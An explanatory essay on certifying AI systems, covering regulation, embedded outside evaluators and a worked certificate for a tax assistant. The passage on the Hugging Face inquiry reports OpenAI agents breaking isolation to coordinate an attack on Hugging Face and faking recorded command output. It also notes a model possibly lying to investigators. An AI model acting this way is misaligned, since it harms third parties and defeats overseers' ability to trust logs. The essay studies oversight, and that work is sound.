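California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require an audit.

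Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the definition of such an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation and injured nobody, and it did not trigger mandatory reporting.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools comes closer to certifying behaviour. Since 2023, employers using such a tool have had to hire an independent auditor every year to compare how often it selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group, and to publish a summary of the results. A tool with very uneven results can still satisfy this law, though the employer may be violating anti-discrimination laws. Proposed federal legislation would add audit requirements for frontier developers.

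### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of frontier models mostly negotiate their access with the companies, and the terms limit what they can conclude. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published post. Readers can use the findings in such a post, but they can't take the absence of a criticism as evidence that the evaluators had none.

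Anthropic offered more in October, on terms described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

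The first large test of an arrangement like this came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

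These terms let METR reach a conclusion it could not have reached from outside, but they don't let a reader check it. Investors who read a company's accounts don't see the auditor's working papers either, but they can rely on professional standards and the auditor's legal liability. Frontier AI evaluation has no comparable system yet.

OpenAI's embedded assessors work on narrower questions:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It looks at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.
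- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce will examine how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of its task.

Transluce could therefore conclude that OpenAI's evaluations are good or bad at detecting deception. Determining whether OpenAI's models deceive people would be a different finding, and much harder to reach in six weeks.

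OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think the programme falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Every certifier should ask for that right, so that readers know what the evaluator couldn't see and can discount the findings accordingly.

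### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the outside inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms of the inquiry.

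Their six days at OpenAI fell into three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, and invited them back after they questioned how it had assembled the data and noted that the data were incomplete. The seven agreed questions were:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?
4. In what order did the main events happen?
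5. How did the agents work together?
6. What was their reasoning?
7. Did they try to conceal their actions?

None of these questions concerns OpenAI's conduct. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies among the matters out of scope. OpenAI used its right to redact, but the researchers reported that, apart from what they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

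Under these terms, the researchers could establish that particular events took place. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The tax certifier could check the company's logs the same way, by sending requests through ordinary accounts and looking for them in the files she receives.

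Establishing that something had not happened was much harder. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the recorded output of commands. All the fakes the researchers found were small and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better ones. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

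The inquiry gives no grounds for certifying that OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help find improvements. Advice on improvements is useful to OpenAI, but an outsider would need to see tests of the improved system before certifying a fix.

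### Reasonable and limited assurance

Financial auditors give conclusions of two strengths. In a full audit, they gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and give a positive opinion, such as that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects". A review involves less work, mainly questions to management and checks for unusual figures. It gives limited assurance, and the reviewer words the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

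The tax certifier can make a positive statement with a number in it because she tested a random sample. If she had spent an afternoon trying requests that occurred to her, she could report only that nothing had come to her attention. Many of the Hugging Face researchers' statements about concealment take this weaker form. The researchers report that they did not see agents alter the main transcripts but could not rule it out.

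An auditor who cannot get important evidence must qualify the opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, decline to give one. A certifier whose client withholds a fifth of the logs should do the same.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in January 2026, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, auditors at AAL-2 and above need deep access for months. They examine the company's systems and its governance, risk management, security and safety processes, and may interview staff about how these processes work in practice. Six days at OpenAI would be too short for AAL-2. Apollo's four months might be long enough, but the agreed limits on its access and its focus on one kind of risk would probably keep it below that level.

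The levels describe the depth of an audit, so a high level does not mean a good result. An auditor could establish at AAL-4 that a company's safeguards are poor. The level matters most for claims about a company's internal conduct.

### False confidence

Critics of certificates fear that people will assume the certifier checked more than it did. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and describes its value to nervous corporate customers. But OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its agents attacked Hugging Face.

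Weak certificates may attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied websites carrying the privacy seal of TRUSTe, which checked little before granting it. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. A seal most helps a business that customers would otherwise distrust, so a certifier who checks little will get many such applicants.

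A further objection concerns who does the checking. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The independence rules for accountants might disqualify some of METR's staff. The Hugging Face report lends the objection some support. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

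Defenders can reply that without certificates, buyers would have only the company's word. METR has also told readers unwelcome things, including that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. An evaluator who only wanted to reassure the public would have left that out. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that METR speaks for the company, but not to the point about authority, because an invited evaluator can publish criticism but cannot make the company change anything. The tax authority has more power over its supplier because it can refuse to use the assistant.

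The best protection against false confidence is a certificate specific enough to turn out wrong. Later results can publicly contradict a certificate that states a failure rate, the population it applies to and the conditions for withdrawal, unlike a trust mark on a website, which gives no failure rate.

### A model from watermarking

*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) proposes a certificate that comes close to what the tax authority needs, although it concerns another condition. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. The proposed certificate is for providers that meet this duty by giving their text a hidden statistical pattern.

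The certificate would have no official standing and would not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Signing the Commission's voluntary code of practice doesn't give one either, but providers who don't sign must explain and document how their own measures satisfy the law.

A simulation shows why the certificate has to specify the test conditions. Delbianco and colleagues used unedited watermarked texts to set their detector so that it wrongly ruled out the watermark in about 10% of them. When they replaced 15% of the tokens, it did so in between 80% and 99.8% of texts. With 10% of the tokens replaced, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of texts about 200 tokens long and 90% of those about 3,200 tokens long. The code requires signatories to watermark text longer than 200 tokens, so a provider could comply and still be unable to confirm the watermark in many short texts.

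Their certificate includes these fields, each of which has a counterpart for the tax assistant:

| Field for watermarks | Counterpart for the tax assistant |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, watermark and detector | Versions of the model, instructions and filters |
| Languages, subjects, lengths and exclusions | The kinds of request covered |
| How the tester established which texts carry the mark | How lawyers decided which requests are unlawful |
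| Effect of the watermark on quality | Share of lawful requests that get help |
| Which edits the watermark survives | Which disguises and formats the test included |
| Error levels, sample sizes and validity date | Confidence bounds, sample sizes and expiry |
| How outsiders can run the detector | How outsiders can repeat the test |
| Custody of secret keys and tests for abuse | Protection of the hidden test questions |
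| Monitoring and corrective action | Monitoring and grounds for withdrawal |

They also list what the evidence doesn't establish. Knowing a detector's error rates, for example, doesn't prove that its result for a single disputed document is correct. The tax certificate needs a similar list.

### What happens after the certificate is issued

The watermark fields cover the test thoroughly but provide no route for a person to contest a result. Konrad and colleagues include this in Verification Coverage, their name for the six-part score in which one zero blocks authorisation. They suggest evidence for each part:

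- **Domain coverage:** the share of real use that falls within the authorized scope.
- **Verifier strength:** a check on each output, and evidence that the evaluators are good enough to judge the system.
- **Monitoring:** a statistically valid plan for detecting failures after release.
- **Accountability:** a named party responsible for the deployment.
- **Contestability:** a way to appeal, with records of response times and outcomes.
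- **Revocation:** written triggers, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act.

Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average as a supplement but insist on publishing all six results, because a good average can hide a missing part.

The tax certificate should give a number for the first item. Suppose 60% of unlawful requests arrive as typed English and the certificate covers only those. If the assistant answered every other unlawful request, its overall failure rate would be at least 40%, and the certificate would still be true.

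### A certificate for the tax assistant

The certifier has now tested the assistant on 3,000 unlawful requests and found 4 failures. She has also tested 1,000 lawful requests, of which the assistant helped with 920. Her certificate might read as follows (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | An accountancy firm with no other business with the company. The company paid a fixed fee, due whatever the result. |
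| System | TaxHelp 4.2, with the instructions, filters, reference documents and settings whose fingerprints appear in the annex. For the rented model, the firm relied on its provider's signed statement that the version did not change during the test. |
| Condition | Refuse requests for help that are unlawful under national tax law as of 2 November 2026, and help with lawful ones. |
| Population | Unlawful requests that users typed in English as the first message of a conversation between January and April 2026. These made up about 60% of all unlawful requests in that period. |
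| Test | The firm drew 3,000 requests at random and sent each once to the live service between 9 and 13 November 2026. It registered this plan beforehand. |
| Judge | Two tax lawyers ruled on every reply separately, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Unlawful requests | The assistant helped with 4 of 3,000. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in this population is below 0.31%. |
| Lawful requests | Lawyers wrote a similar but lawful version of 1,000 of the requests, chosen at random. The assistant helped with 920. With 95% confidence, it helps with at least 90.4% of such requests. |
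| Access | Inputs, outputs, instructions and filter code. The firm did not see token probabilities, weights or activations. |
| Exclusions | Other languages, attachments, later messages in a conversation, and new methods of attack. The firm did not assess whether the tax advice was correct, how the model reached its replies, or what data it was trained on. |
| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 30 April 2027. |
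| Monitoring | Each week, lawyers rule on 50 randomly chosen replies to unlawful requests of the kind covered. |
| Withdrawal | The firm's head of certification withdraws the certificate within two working days if the system or the relevant law changes, if the company withholds records, or if the first 1,000 monitored replies include seven failures. |
| Complaints | Users can send a disputed reply to the firm, which rules within ten working days and publishes the number of complaints it upholds. |

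The company hoped to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but four failures in 3,000 don't support that. The 0.31% figure also depends on the lawyers' rulings, and an imperfect software judge would have raised it.

Each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence on its own. Both hold together with at least 90% confidence, because their chances of error add up to at most 10%.

The limit of seven failures keeps false alarms rare. If the true rate were 0.31%, the firm would expect about three failures in 1,000 replies, and the chance of seven or more would be about 4%. But it is slow to detect a real increase. If an unreported update raised the rate to 2%, seven failures would take about seven weeks to appear on average. Reviewing 250 replies a week would cut this to about ten days.

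The company will want to repair the four faults, but a repair changes the system and so ends the certificate. That could tempt the company to leave the faults unrepaired until May. To avoid this, the firm could suspend the certificate during urgent repairs and reinstate it after testing the new version on fresh requests.

### The same results, badly worded

The company's marketing department might prefer this version:

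> TaxHelp is certified safe and compliant. Independent experts with full access tested thousands of real-world requests and found it 99.9% accurate. TaxHelp checks the law before every reply and answers only lawful requests. It meets ISO/IEC 42001.

Almost every phrase is an overclaim:

| Wording | Overclaim | What the company could write |
|---|---|---|
| "TaxHelp" | Includes every past and future version | TaxHelp 4.2, until 30 April 2027 |
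| "certified safe and compliant" | Names no condition or issuer, and "safe" includes harms that nobody tested | The condition and the firm's name |
| "Independent experts with full access" | Omits who paid, and the firm never saw the weights or activations | The company paid, and the firm had no access to the model's internals |
| "thousands of real-world requests" | Lawyers wrote 1,000 of the requests, and none had attachments | 3,000 requests from users and 1,000 from lawyers, all typed in English |
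| "99.9% accurate" | Rounds up the refusal rate in the sample, ignores chance and the 80 lawful requests refused, and suggests that somebody checked the tax advice | A failure rate below 0.31% on unlawful requests, and help with at least 90.4% of similar lawful ones |
| "checks the law before every reply" | Makes a claim about mechanism from outputs alone | Nothing |
| "answers only lawful requests" | Four recorded replies refute it | The assistant helped with 4 of 3,000 unlawful requests |
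| "It meets ISO/IEC 42001" | Attributes the company's certificate to the product | The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the activities it lists |

Few customers will read the full certificate, so the firm should also write a short version and require the company to quote it unchanged: "In November 2026, TaxHelp 4.2 helped with 4 of 3,000 unlawful requests and 920 of 1,000 similar lawful ones. The test covered single questions typed in English and did not assess whether the tax advice was correct."
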